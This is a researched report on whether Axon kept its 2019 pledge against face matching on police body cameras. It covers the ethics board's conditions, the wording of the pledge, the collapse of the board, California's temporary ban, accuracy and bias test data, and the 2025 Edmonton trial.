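# Whether Axon kept its 2019 pledge against facial recognition on police body cameras

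## What Axon promised in June 2019

Axon Enterprise, of Scottsdale, Arizona, makes Tasers and is the largest manufacturer of police body cameras. On 27 June 2019 the company announced that it would not sell face matching on those cameras "at this time". Face matching is software that identifies a person by comparing their face with a database of known faces. In December 2025 Axon began testing it on body cameras worn by police in Edmonton, Canada. Whether Axon broke its pledge depends a good deal on exactly what it promised in 2019. Its outside advisers had asked for a broader promise than the one it made.

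### Axon and its ethics board

Rick Smith founded Axon in 1993, and it traded as Taser International until 2017. By 2019 it had worked with more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies worldwide, and its customers included 48 of 79 major city agencies in North America, according to NPR's *Major Police Body Camera Manufacturer Rejects Facial Recognition Software* (2019). Cameras were getting cheaper, as NPR's *Body Camera Maker Weighs Adding Facial Recognition Technology* (2018) explained, and Axon was turning to subscriptions for storage and software. It had a commercial reason to want face matching, because real-time face recognition could help sell those subscriptions.

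On 26 April 2018 Axon (2018) announced an AI ethics board of outside experts to help guide its development of AI products. The announcement did not directly mention face recognition, but the magazine Reason reported that Smith told the *Washington Post* the technology was "under active consideration". According to IAPP's *Advocates urge Axon to abandon facial recognition consideration*, Smith also said that Axon was not developing it at the time, but that the potential benefits were too promising to ignore.

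The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and 41 other organisations, including the ACLU and the NAACP, wrote to the new board the same day (EFF, 2018). They put real-time face recognition on live body camera video at the top of their list of products that were "categorically unethical to deploy". They argued that it would deter people from protesting and inevitably mistake some innocent people for suspects, and that an alert could lead an officer to overestimate the danger and use more force. The signatories thought no policy or safeguard could reduce these risks enough, so better accuracy would not have changed their position. Harlan Yu of Upturn, which also signed the letter, spoke of drawing "a bright ethical line" (Stanford CIS, *Axon's police body cams could be getting an AI upgrade*).

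In a 2018 interview with NPR, Smith, Axon's chief executive, called it "counterproductive to say that a technology is unethical and should never be developed". That August, he told investors that face recognition was not yet accurate enough for body cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. That objection could stop applying if the technology became more accurate.

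By mid-2019 the ethics board had eleven members, including police chiefs, computer scientists, civil liberties lawyers and a community organiser. It could only advise Axon. In its first report, the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board (2019) described its purpose as guiding the company, "not to formally approve particular products". Xconomy's *As Cities Ban Face Recognition, Body-Cam Firm Axon Also Nixes It* judged the board less than fully independent because Axon picked the first members, paid each of them up to $15,000 a year and sent Smith and other executives to the meetings. Members also signed limited non-disclosure agreements about unreleased products, but the board wrote that Axon had never refused it information. Axon brought in the Policing Project, a centre at New York University School of Law directed by board member Barry Friedman, to run the board's agenda.

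### Matching, detection and re-identification

"Face recognition" covers several different operations, and the board adopted Axon's way of separating them:

- **Face detection** finds that an image contains a face, without establishing whose it is.
- **Face re-identification** finds the same face again within a video, still without needing a name.
- **Face matching** compares a face with a database to establish who the person is. Most people mean this when they talk about face recognition.

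In 2019 Axon was developing detection and re-identification, mainly for redaction. Police departments often have to blur bystanders before releasing footage, and software can do this much faster if it can find each face (detection) and follow it from frame to frame (re-identification). Axon had released Redaction Assistant that May, but re-identification was not yet in any product. The ethics board strongly supported this work because the cost of redaction can keep footage from the public.

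Axon told the board that none of its staff were working on a face matching product, although the company was following the field closely and doing its own research. The board understood that this research had so far gone into making the training data for face *detection* more representative of the population, but noted that the knowledge could later be used for other purposes.

A face matching system can wrongly match a face to someone on a list (a false positive) or miss someone who is on it (a false negative). Such systems generally score how alike two faces are and report a match above some threshold, so raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The board therefore preferred to discuss the two error rates separately and avoided the word "accuracy".

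### What the board found

The board concluded that face recognition was "not currently reliable enough to ethically justify its use on body-worn cameras". It argued that a claim of 99% accuracy means nothing without details of the camera's movement, the distance and angle of the face, the light and the computer used. The technology might work well for comparing a person at a booking desk with an existing mugshot. Matching faces from a moving officer's body camera is much harder, and the board understood the technology to perform "quite poorly" there on both false matches and missed matches. This was an informed judgement, and the board gave no measurements to support it.

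Even a low error rate can matter on a busy street. Suppose a camera compares 2,000 passers-by with a watch list during a shift and wrongly flags one in a thousand. The officer would get two false alerts and may not have passed anyone on the list.

Face recognition also had higher rates of both false positives and false negatives for women than for men, for young people than for older people, and for people of colour than for white people. The board blamed this partly on unrepresentative training images. Because American policing already had large racial disparities, the board called deployment "a complete non-starter" without "something approaching parity".

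The board also worked through three hypothetical uses with Axon's staff. It chose uses that seemed relatively uncontroversial, but all three proved more difficult than expected. For each, the board asked what problem the technology would solve before considering the drawbacks.

Face matching could spare a driver who has forgotten her licence a trip to the police station, which the board considered a great potential benefit. But nobody could say how often such trips happen. The board's police members made informal enquiries and heard that they might be fairly common, which is weak support for a new surveillance tool. Asking for the driver's consent would not be enough to justify face matching either, because people often do not feel free to refuse a police officer.

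The board found the search for missing persons more compelling, with families volunteering the photographs. Police could tolerate more false positives in these searches, since mistakenly approaching someone who resembles a lost dementia patient does comparatively little harm. A false negative could wrongly rule out an abducted child. The board still questioned whether the police should hold such a register, or a third party instead.

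The remaining case was a small "most wanted" list, the closest of the three to the watch list that Edmonton's police would later use. A false positive is more dangerous here, because it leads an officer to expect a hostile encounter with someone who is innocent. The board saw the benefit of finding the most serious violent offenders, but it also worried about who else would end up on the list. The vast majority of open warrants in the United States concern low-level offences. In early 2019 New Jersey's Supreme Court dismissed nearly 790,000 old warrants for matters such as parking and speeding. In Ferguson, Missouri, 92% of the municipal court's arrest warrants in 2013 were in cases against African Americans. A system that matched faces against open warrants would reproduce those disparities in street policing, even if it recognised faces accurately.

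The board gave no verdict for or against any of the three uses.

### The conditions

The board's conclusions amount to five conditions for face matching on body cameras:

1. **Far greater accuracy.** The technology must make far fewer errors of both kinds under the real conditions in which a body camera operates.
2. **Equal performance across groups.** It must work equally well across races, ethnicities, genders and other identity groups.
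3. **A restricted product.** The maker must limit what the product can do at the time of sale, so that the police customer cannot freely customize it or turn it to other uses.
4. **Open democratic approval.** A jurisdiction must go through an open and transparent process, with real opportunity for the public to object, before it adopts the technology.
5. **Evidence of benefit.** Development must start from real-world evidence that the product would solve an existing problem. Without that, the board saw no need to discuss costs or adoption.

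The board put no number on any of these requirements. It did not specify what "far greater" was compared with or who would measure it, and it wavered between "equally well" and "something approaching parity". This left room to argue later that the technology had become good enough. The requirement of democratic approval differs from the others because it falls on governments. Axon could honour it only by declining to supply a police force whose community had not had a say.

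Meeting the conditions on accuracy and equality would not have been enough to permit face recognition on body cameras. The board described them as prerequisites and wrote that, once the technology met them, it would again consider whether such use "can ever be ethically justifiable".

All five conditions came from the board. Axon had made a separate promise in the operating principles that it and the board settled at their first meeting in 2018. The company would give the board a chance to discuss the pros and cons of any new technology with substantial ethical risks before launching the product. The principle did not give the board a veto. It had no expiry date, but it depended on there being a functioning board.

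### What Axon actually said

The board asked Axon to respond in public, and the company did so on 27 June. In a statement to Gizmodo, it wrote that "we, as a company, agree with" the board's conclusion, citing serious ethical concerns and the technical limits of body cameras. It then pledged that, consistent with the board's recommendation, it "will not be commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time" (quoted in The Register's *US cop body cam maker says it won't ship face-recog tech*, 2019).

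The recommendation itself was broader, as a comparison of the two texts makes plain.

| | What the board asked for | What Axon pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | not to proceed with "the development" of face matching products | not to be "commercializing" them |
| Products | face matching products generally, including on body cameras and in Axon Evidence, the company's software for storing and managing footage | "on our body cameras" |
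| Duration | no end date | "at this time" |

The change of verb matters most, because a company that builds and tests a face matching system without selling it is developing a product, but is much less clearly commercializing one. An unpaid trial on body cameras would therefore go against the board's request, but whether it broke the pledge would depend on how broadly one reads "commercializing". The pledge also left out Axon Evidence, where software could run on recorded footage after an officer's shift, without the limits of a camera's battery.

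Axon's phrase "at this time" is easier to defend as a fair response to the board, which had itself found that the technology was "not currently" reliable enough. The board's members expected to revisit the subject as the technology improved, but unlike Axon, they said what would have to change first.

Axon gave no date for revisiting the pledge and no performance threshold in the passages that reporters quoted. The company told Gizmodo that face matching "deserves further research to better understand and solve for the key issues", including ways to remove bias from algorithms. Axon also said, in a press release quoted in Vice's *Police Body Cam Company Says it Won't Use Facial Recognition (For Now)*, that its AI team would keep evaluating the technology and keep the board informed.

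Mike Wagers, the Axon vice president who served as the company's liaison with the board, came closest to stating a condition. He told NPR in an interview that Axon would not commercialize the technology "until the board has had a chance to deliberate" about an ethical framework for it. The next meeting was due that September. Taken literally, his remark required the board only to deliberate, not to agree. Like the operating principles, it suggests that if Axon committed to anything, it was to consult the ethics board before changing course. Most of the board's members resigned in 2022 in a dispute over Taser-armed drones, which The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) described.

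### How people read the pledge in 2019

The Policing Project believed Axon had promised more than the company stated publicly. Its *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off* repeated the board's call for Axon not to proceed with developing face matching products and reported that Axon "agreed to this and other recommendations". The Policing Project staffed the board and may have had assurances that Axon did not publish.

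Critics immediately noticed the qualifier "at this time." Techdirt's *Axon Ethics Board Pulls Plug On Facial Recognition Tech* (2019) set the phrase apart from the rest of the pledge as a caveat and warned that Axon could revisit the matter whenever it liked. Vice wrote that the ban was not permanent or indefinite. Jake Laperruque of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told NPR that "we can't expect the company to stick to this pledge" and that only legislation would protect the public.

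Axon had written that technology moves faster than legislatures and courts, so companies must think through the ethics themselves. EFF drew the opposite lesson and urged support for a California bill to keep biometric technology off police body cameras. The campaign group Privacy International argued in *Real-time facial recognition should never be coupled with body-worn cameras* that even a perfectly accurate system would turn a tool for holding police to account into one for mass surveillance, and could make people afraid to approach an officer or attend a protest. The coalition had taken essentially the same position in 2018, but neither Axon nor its board had adopted it.

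Some accounts of the pledge soon left out the words "at this time", including one by an Axon employee. Chuck Cho, a machine learning specialist at the company, described the pledge in CSAIL Alliances' *Member Success Case Study* (2019), a promotional document from the industry programme of MIT's computer science laboratory. Cho said Axon had publicly stated that it "will not be commercializing face matching products" for its body cameras, and that it encouraged other companies to consider doing the same. Readers could have taken this to mean that the pledge was open-ended, although an employee's summary hardly changes a company's commitment, and the document linked to Axon's original announcement.

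## The pledge from 2019 to 2025

There is no public evidence that Axon sold a body camera with face matching, or tested one with a police force, between June 2019 and December 2025. So Axon kept to the pledge's literal wording for more than six years. In that time, however, it lost the ethics board with which it had promised to reconsider the question, and California's ban on the technology took effect and expired.

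### Axon's body cameras

The evidence that Axon kept its pledge is strongest for the first three years. Nine members of its ethics board resigned in June 2022 in a dispute over armed drones. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits their influence for Axon "not equipping any of its products with facial recognition capabilities". Board members had access to information about unreleased products, and these nine were leaving because they no longer trusted the company, so they had little reason to give it undeserved credit.

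From mid-2022, the evidence that Axon kept its pledge comes mostly from Axon itself. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, presented the Edmonton trial as the end of a pause during which the company had done only "controlled, lab-based research". By then, no outside body with comparable access was reporting publicly on Axon's plans. Sales to police forces tend to leave traces in contracts and public records, so an unnoticed sale is unlikely, but a small unannounced test would be harder to rule out.

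### Research in the laboratory

Smith wrote that this research had continued "over the past five years", or since about the end of 2020. The ethics board still existed for the first eighteen months of that period. Axon had promised in 2019 to keep it informed, but it is unclear whether Axon did. After its report on face recognition, the board published two more, one on automated licence plate readers and one on its work in 2020. The summaries in the Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon Ai Ethics Board* mention neither a further review of face matching nor the ethical framework that Wagers had expected the board to deliberate about. The members may have discussed it in private.

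Axon does not appear to have published any results either. In December 2025, Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, called on the company to disclose its evaluations and wanted more evidence that the technology had improved since 2019, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado. This suggests he had not seen convincing results while on the board.

It is also unclear how much of the technology was Axon's own. Two months before the pledge, Biometric Update's *Axon says facial biometric software for police body and vehicle cameras* described three Axon patent filings on face software and reported that the face recognition company Kairos had refused to supply Axon. By December 2025 Axon was using another company's face recognition model and would not tell the Associated Press whose. The laboratory work may therefore have been largely testing other firms' software. Either way,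 it was consistent with what Axon said in 2019, when it reserved the right to keep studying face matching.

### Evidence software, live video and vehicle cameras

The board had asked Axon to keep face matching out of its other products too. Of these, Axon Fusus has the most obvious use for it. The platform puts live video from body cameras, drones, street cameras and private businesses on a single screen for police. Charley Moore, an Axon product manager, told a Stanford meeting in February 2026 that "today Fusus does not provide facial recognition" (Stanford Law School's *Charley Moore* (2026)). Police can search the video for vehicles, or for people by shirt colour, trousers and shoes. The City of Orlando's *Privacy FAQs* state more broadly that Fusus neither uses face recognition nor integrates with any system that does.

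Police can still search by clothing to find an unnamed person on many cameras. This raises some of the same surveillance concerns as facial recognition, but it does not identify the person. Fusus also comes with a small box that adds AI analysis to cameras without it. If Axon changed its policy, it could use the box to add face matching to other companies' cameras.

In 2020 Axon announced Fleet 3, an in-car video system that reads licence plates. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* reports that the board reviewed the system and that Axon accepted nearly all of the board's recommendations. Axon also disconnected a feature that let the public send social media posts to the police, after board members raised concerns about privacy and fake videos. The board clearly had some influence in these years, including on products Axon had already built.

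Recorded footage is a bigger gap in the pledge, because police can download it and run it through another company's face recognition software, as Quartz pointed out in June 2019. This later became easier. In October 2024 Veritone, an AI company, announced that its evidence management system could automatically import data from Axon's Evidence.com. According to Police1, that system also works with an application called IDentify, which Veritone says compares faces in photographs and video with a police force's database of known offenders.

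A police force could therefore record someone on an Axon camera, store the footage with Axon and identify the person with Veritone's software. Veritone's announcement did not mention this use or name a force doing it, and Axon would not be selling the face matching. The pledge never covered what customers did with their own footage, so it did not mean that police would not run face recognition on Axon video.

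### The Taser drone and the end of the ethics board

The ethics board had spent more than a year considering a drone armed with a Taser. Axon proposed a limited pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8–4 to recommend against the pilot. It also set out the controls it would want if Axon went ahead anyway, and had begun work on a public report.

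On 2 June 2022, less than ten days after a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and link them to cameras that streamed live video. The board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings. The operating principles required Axon to consult the board before going public, and Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged Rick not to go public" without doing so.

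Smith at first defended the announcement. He told the Associated Press that the drone could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, as MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported. On Monday 6 June nine of the board's twelve members resigned. The same day Axon said that it was halting the project, according to Balsamo (2022), in *Company halts plans for Taser drone*. (The Associated Press wrote in 2025 that Friedman and seven others had resigned, but the statement carries nine names.)

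The members gave several reasons. They thought the drones had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings and would distract from better solutions, and many of them felt Axon was exploiting the recent killings in Uvalde and Buffalo. They also objected to the cameras. The board had warned Axon for years against real-time, persistent surveillance, and the members expected it to harm communities of colour and others that police already watched too closely. Above all, Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. They could accept the company sometimes rejecting their advice, but they objected to it rushing ahead while they were urging it to wait.

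That last complaint is directly relevant to face matching. In 2018 Axon promised to let the board discuss a risky technology before *launching* a product, and it could have argued that announcing a plan was not a launch. The board's chair clearly read the commitment more broadly. Either way, the dispute showed that a right to be consulted gave little protection when the chief executive was in a hurry.

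The halt did not mark a lasting change of mind. By April 2023 Axon was again writing about exploring "less-lethal robotic payloads", and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. In a report that November, Axon (2023) maintained that someone should develop Taser drones and that no organisation was better placed to do it, although the company had not shipped any.

### The Ethics and Equity Advisory Council

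Axon set up a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, in the United States in September 2022 and announced a British branch the following month (Axon, 2022). In 2023 the two had 18 members in total. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* describes the members as community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics. They include Jeff Taylor, a former prisoner who writes legislation on drug treatment and sentencing; Broderick Turner, a marketing professor who studies how body camera video affects people's judgement; and Allyson MacVean, a professor of policing. Giles Herdale, a British specialist in digital policing, had joined the old ethics board in 2021 and did not sign the resignation statement.

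Several of these people know far more than most technology advisers about what it is like to be policed. But none of the biographies on Axon's page describes a computer vision researcher who could check a vendor's claims about error rates, whereas the ethics board had included computer scientists.

The council's role is also narrower, because it gives its views on only "a limited number of early stage products per year". It helps design training and a racial equity toolkit for product teams, and Axon says it has a direct relationship with the company's board of directors. Like the ethics board, the council has no veto. The Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder that wanted Axon to abandon the armed drones, complained that Smith "still does not commit to heeding" the council.

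Axon calls the council independent, but The Markup reported in 2023 that an Axon executive vice president led it. Axon lists managing the council among Regina Holloway's duties. The company had hired her from the Policing Project after the ethics board urged it to treat communities as its real customers. The old ethics board also had ties to Axon, but outside staff drafted its reports, and it published its recommendations even when Axon might not follow them.

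In September 2023, The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles, and Axon declined to make members available for interviews. The old board's reports also appeared to be missing from Axon's website. Axon has since published a year-end report on the council for 2023, which it expanded the next year into a general *Responsible Innovation Report*. The public therefore learns about the council's work through Axon's own publications.

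Axon's commitments to consult on face recognition had referred to the ethics board, so after June 2022 the company could no longer keep them as originally made. It could have given the council the same right to discuss risky technologies in advance, but reviewing a few selected products is a much smaller role. In an April account of the council's recent work, Axon (2025) described the council's advice on Draft One, a tool that writes police reports with AI, and on a framework for responsible innovation. The account did not mention face recognition, although the Edmonton trial was about seven months away. Smith later wrote that Axon was proceeding with "insights" from the council, without saying what they were.

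### California's temporary ban

Critics had warned in 2019 that only legislation could be relied on, and California had such legislation for three years. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Axon’s Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras* cited the pledge in urging legislators to pass AB 1215, a bill by Assembly member Phil Ting. The ACLU of Southern California noted that Ting added a three-year limit before the final votes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 8 October 2019.

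From 1 January 2020, California law prohibited police from installing, activating or using biometric surveillance with an officer's camera or the data it collected, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2023). This was stricter than Axon's pledge because it applied to recorded footage and to every company's software, so a California police force could not lawfully have run its body camera video through a program like IDentify. But the law bound police, not manufacturers, so Axon could still have developed face matching in California and sold it in other states.

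The ban expired on 1 January 2023. One bill had tried to keep it in force, and legislators introduced two more after it lapsed:

- SB 1038, introduced in 2022, would have made the ban permanent, as ACLU California Action explained. It did not become law.
- AB 642, which Ting introduced in 2023, would have allowed police to use face recognition under certain restrictions. It failed in February 2024, according to CalMatters' *AB 642* (2023).
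- AB 1034, by Assembly member Lori Wilson, would have restored the ban until 2027. It passed the Assembly by 41 votes to 17 in May 2023 and a Senate committee by 4 to 1 in June. Legislators later replaced its contents, and ACLU California Action's *The Freedom from Surveillance Act (AB 1034)* lists it as dead.

Ting's change of approach divided former allies. Biometric Update's *California skeptic of facial recognition use by cops now sees an opportunity* reported that Ting told Government Technology "we actually have no safeguards" with the ban gone, while a deputy managing director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said AB 642 would erode privacy. Four years after Axon's pledge, the California Legislature's *CA AB1034* cited the company's refusal to put face recognition on its cameras as a reason to restore the ban, but omitted the pledge's qualifier "at this time".

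California was the largest state to block face recognition on body cameras, according to the ACLU of Southern California's *The Body Camera Accountability Act (AB 1215)*. Oregon and New Hampshire already had restrictions. The Associated Press reported in December 2025 that several other states and dozens of cities had tried to limit police use of face recognition more generally, while the Trump administration was trying to discourage states from regulating AI.

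### Other camera makers

Other companies offered face matching on body cameras while Axon held back. The British company Digital Barriers was already selling a camera that compared faces with watch lists live, and called it the first of its kind (Biometric Update's *Digital Barriers releases live facial recognition system for body-worn cameras*). In the United States, Wolfcom, a smaller rival of Axon, wrote to police departments in May 2019 asking them to test live face recognition for its Halo camera, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Wolfcom’s Facial Recognition Body Cameras*. Input reported that police in Los Lunas, New Mexico, began using a test version on 4 March 2020.

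Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, stayed nearer to Axon's position. It told the Associated Press in 2025 that it could add face recognition to its body cameras but had "intentionally abstained from deploying this feature for proactive identification". Like Axon in 2019, Motorola did not rule out using it later.

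## Why Axon resumed testing in December 2025, and the objections

On 2 December 2025 Rick Smith announced that police in Edmonton would test face matching on Axon body cameras. He argued that the technology had improved enough since 2019 to justify a careful trial. Independent tests show that the technology has generally improved, but Axon published no error rates for its own system. The principles Smith offered also fall well short of the ethics board's conditions on equal performance, restricted uses and public consent.

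### Smith's reasons

Smith described the 2019 decision as a pause, with Axon "the first in our industry to say: not yet". He attributed it to concerns about bias, accuracy and oversight, without mentioning the ethics board that had raised them. "Pause" is a fair reading of the pledge's words "at this time", but it makes resuming sound like the expected next step. The board had left open whether face matching on body cameras could ever be justified.

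He said Axon was resuming testing mainly because the technology had become "significantly more accurate", oversight frameworks were clearer, and police still wanted tools to help them solve crimes. Face recognition was already in phones, airports and stadiums, so he thought police would encounter it whatever Axon did.

The claim about oversight is only partly right. The European Union bans live face recognition by police in public places, with narrow exceptions, and 15 American states had limited police use by January 2025, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). Those rules are fairly clear, but they mostly restrict the technology. Britain still had no law specifically for face recognition, although its police have scanned millions of faces.

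Smith also cited opinion polls as evidence that the public generally supports these uses with guardrails. In the United States, 78% of adults thought face recognition could help find missing people and 74% thought it could help solve crimes faster. In Britain, 84% believed the police already used it. These figures measure whether people think the technology is useful or already in use, not whether they want it on police body cameras.

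Smith said Axon chose to start outside the United States, in places where police use of face recognition was already expanding and where there was momentum for responsible adoption. Edmonton's police were a long-standing partner and had already used the technology. Axon could then apply what it learned to later tests, "including within the United States". Smith did not say whether American laws or public opposition influenced the choice.

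"This is not a launch," he wrote, calling the trial "early-stage field research". He said Axon would deploy the technology only after showing that it brought real benefits with very low rates of harmful error. But the board had asked Axon not to pursue this kind of development.

### The six principles and the board's conditions

Smith set out six principles, which he called a foundation that Axon would refine as it learned. They cover watch lists and privacy, misidentification, human review, humility about results, real-time use, and transparency.

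The sharpest conflict with the Axon AI Ethics Board is over watch lists. Smith wrote that each police agency would set its own list, using clear and transparent processes for adding and keeping people. The board had wanted the manufacturer, not the police, to restrict the uses. Ann-Li Cooke, Axon's director of responsible AI, said the company wanted the Edmonton list to cover only people with serious offences, according to the Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. But the principles don't require later customers to follow that limit, so a police force that listed everyone with an open warrant could plausibly claim to be following them.

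Under the same principle, the system would immediately discard any face that did not resemble someone on the list. The board would probably have liked this, because it is close to the board's preference for one-off face checks that retain no images. The camera's ordinary video would remain, however.

Smith promised to make the chance of naming the wrong person "extremely low", even if the system sometimes missed people on the list. The board favoured this balance for lists of wanted people. But he gave no number, and he set no limit on how far error rates could differ between groups, although the board had made equal performance a condition. He mentioned "equity" only as a general aim.

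Smith also promised that a person would review every match and that the system would present its results as fallible leads. The board had not required human review, so these are extra safeguards, but their value depends on the reviewer. Malwarebytes cites an April 2024 American Civil Liberties Union count of at least seven wrongful arrests in the United States after inaccurate face recognition results. Most if not all of them involved Black people. In a Detroit case, people reviewed a false match and failed to catch the error, and detectives relied heavily on it when they arrested a man in front of his wife and daughter.

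An officer facing a suspect has less time to check than a detective does. Smith recognised this in his principle on immediacy, under which the standards for accuracy and review become stricter as the technology gets closer to real-time use. He did not say what those standards would be.

The transparency principle is weaker than what the board asked for. Axon would work with police agencies to decide how to share information about the tests, while "respecting operational requirements". Telling the public about a trial is useful, but it does not give them the say the board wanted for them.

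None of the six principles requires evidence of benefit in advance. Smith's "guiding test" was that benefits must outweigh costs and risks, and he expected field trials to help show whether they did. This is defensible, since it is hard to measure what a tool does without trying it. But the board had asked for evidence that the problem existed, which police can collect without scanning anyone. For example, they could count how often officers had been hurt by someone they failed to recognise as dangerous, though Smith offered no such figure.

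### How much the technology has improved

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face recognition software. In 2025 the Japanese company NEC had an error rate of 0.07% in a NIST test that searched for faces among 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned rival, announced that it ranked first in that test and had made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry on a separate test with border photographs.

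These numbers are impressive, but they come from still photographs, mostly of people facing a camera. The board's 2019 objection was about moving people, awkward angles and bad light.

NIST has also tested facial recognition on video. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best software of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage of moving people. In each setting, the test allowed both generations the same number of false positives and measured the share of listed people that the software missed.

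| Setting | Missed in 2015 | Missed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Airport-style boarding gate | 9% | 0% |
| Public space | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 35% | 5% |
| Television footage | 62% | 20% |

This is the best evidence for Smith's claim, and the gains are very large. Some of them probably came before 2019, since the comparison starts four years earlier. The footage came from webcams and from consumer, professional and television cameras, not from cameras worn by police. Television footage was the hardest because people often had their heads turned well away from the camera, as they often would in body-camera footage. The table shows only the best software in each setting, and Hom and colleagues stressed that results depended heavily on the algorithm.

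Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, has run a test closer to street policing. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes how researchers ran one company's software on video from five police deployments in London in 2022. In the footage, 401 participants, including actors and police cadets, walked past the cameras among the public. With a watch list of 18,000 faces and a setting that police have used, the software found 89% of listed people. It gave a false alert for about one in 5,700 people who were not listed, well below the limit of one in 1,000 that British police guidance suggests. That rate is a rough estimate, because the researchers scaled it down from a run against 180,000 faces in which only three participants triggered false alerts.

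The conditions were still easier than those a body camera faces. The cameras covered a chosen stretch of street, the weather was sunny, and the organisers asked participants not to look down at their phones. Even so, the share of listed people found ranged from 84% to 93% across locations. A body camera also moves with the officer and has to work at night. Edmonton's police restricted their trial to daylight, so even a good result there would be little evidence of how well the technology works in the dark.

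Police figures from live use look better still. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the London force scanned more than three million faces in a year and had 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. Sussex police scanned 180,000 faces and reported that all 61 alerts were correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. These counts leave out anyone on the list who walked past without triggering an alert. They also come from cameras that police had set up for facial recognition, usually with signs warning the public.

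### Differences between groups

Average accuracy has improved much more clearly than equality between demographic groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives an example of software that produced false positives about 200 times more often for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. With other, much more even software, no group had more than three times the rate of Eastern European women. Part of the 200-fold gap may reflect the database, which held over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women and so offered more chances for a false match. NIST warns against applying the figures to other databases, but they do show that a buyer's choice of software can make a very large difference.

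NIST's *FRTE Demographics* finds that errors vary with age, sex and race, and that missed matches and false positives have different causes. Bad photography can cause missed matches, for instance when a camera underexposes dark skin or points at the wrong angle for someone very tall. False positives differ between groups even in excellent photographs, partly because some groups are under-represented in training data. Better cameras would therefore help with missed matches in the dark, but would not by themselves make false positive rates equal across groups.

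In the London test, differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant at the usual threshold. At a looser threshold they were significant, and the false-alert rate for the worst-affected group exceeded the one-in-1,000 limit. The choice of threshold can therefore affect fairness as well as accuracy. The choice of watch list can too, because its make-up affects which groups receive false alerts. If police set their own lists, Axon cannot guarantee equal performance based on a laboratory test.

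Britain's police database shows that police can go on using biased software for years after something better is available. Quinn reported that the National Physical Laboratory found the database's search software produced false positives for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. Those rates came from a lower threshold, according to the AI Incident Database, and the Home Office said it had since bought software without statistically significant bias. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reported that the software dated from 2020 and that its maker had updated it several times, but the police database had not moved to the newer versions.

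Live use in London has not settled the question. Another of the force's reports counted ten false alerts, eight of them involving Black people, according to BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The police called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. That is reasonable, but ten cases are also too few to show that false alerts affect racial groups equally.

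Axon acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can "disproportionately impact accuracy for darker-skinned individuals". Smith's post gave no error rates, either overall or by group. Axon would not name the supplier of its face recognition model, so outsiders could not look up the model's NIST results. Face recognition has improved in general, but Axon had not shown that its own system met the board's standard on a body camera.

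### A worked example

Even if a facial recognition system rarely flags the wrong person, most of its alerts can be wrong when few of the people scanned are on the watch list. Suppose body cameras scan 10,000 faces, 10 of which belong to people on the list. The system misses 20% of listed people, so it correctly flags 8. It also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other 9,990 people, which adds about 10 false alerts. More than half of the roughly 18 alerts are therefore wrong.

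The second row below shows the result if Axon raises the threshold, so that false positives fall to one in 10,000 but the system misses 40% of listed people. The third row shows the result with the original settings if only one listed person passes the cameras.

| Hypothetical case | True alerts | False alerts | Listed people missed | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, 10 listed people | 8 | about 10 | 2 | 44% |
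| Stricter threshold, 10 listed people | 6 | about 1 | 4 | 86% |
| Original threshold, 1 listed person | 0.8 on average | about 10 | 0.2 on average | 7% |

The stricter threshold makes each alert far more likely to be correct, but officers now get no warning about four of the ten people. An officer who relies on the system might wrongly take the absence of an alert as a sign of safety. Human review can remove some false alerts but cannot recover matches the system missed.

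At the error rates measured in the London test, the same 10,000 faces would produce about nine true alerts and two false ones, a much better result than in the first row. But even with very accurate software, the results depend on how many of the people scanned are on the watchlist. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false.

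### The case for using it

Edmonton's police hoped the technology would eventually warn officers about dangerous people nearby so they could call for help. Kurt Martin, the force's acting superintendent, said the warnings would come only when officers were investigating or responding to a call, not while walking through a crowd. An officer warned that someone has a history of attacking people with weapons could keep a safer distance or wait for a colleague. But a false match carries the danger that the board described in 2019.

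The trial could not test this benefit directly, because officers would receive no alerts. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to test facial recognition body cams from Axon* described the trial as a technical test of the equipment rather than of how officers would use it.

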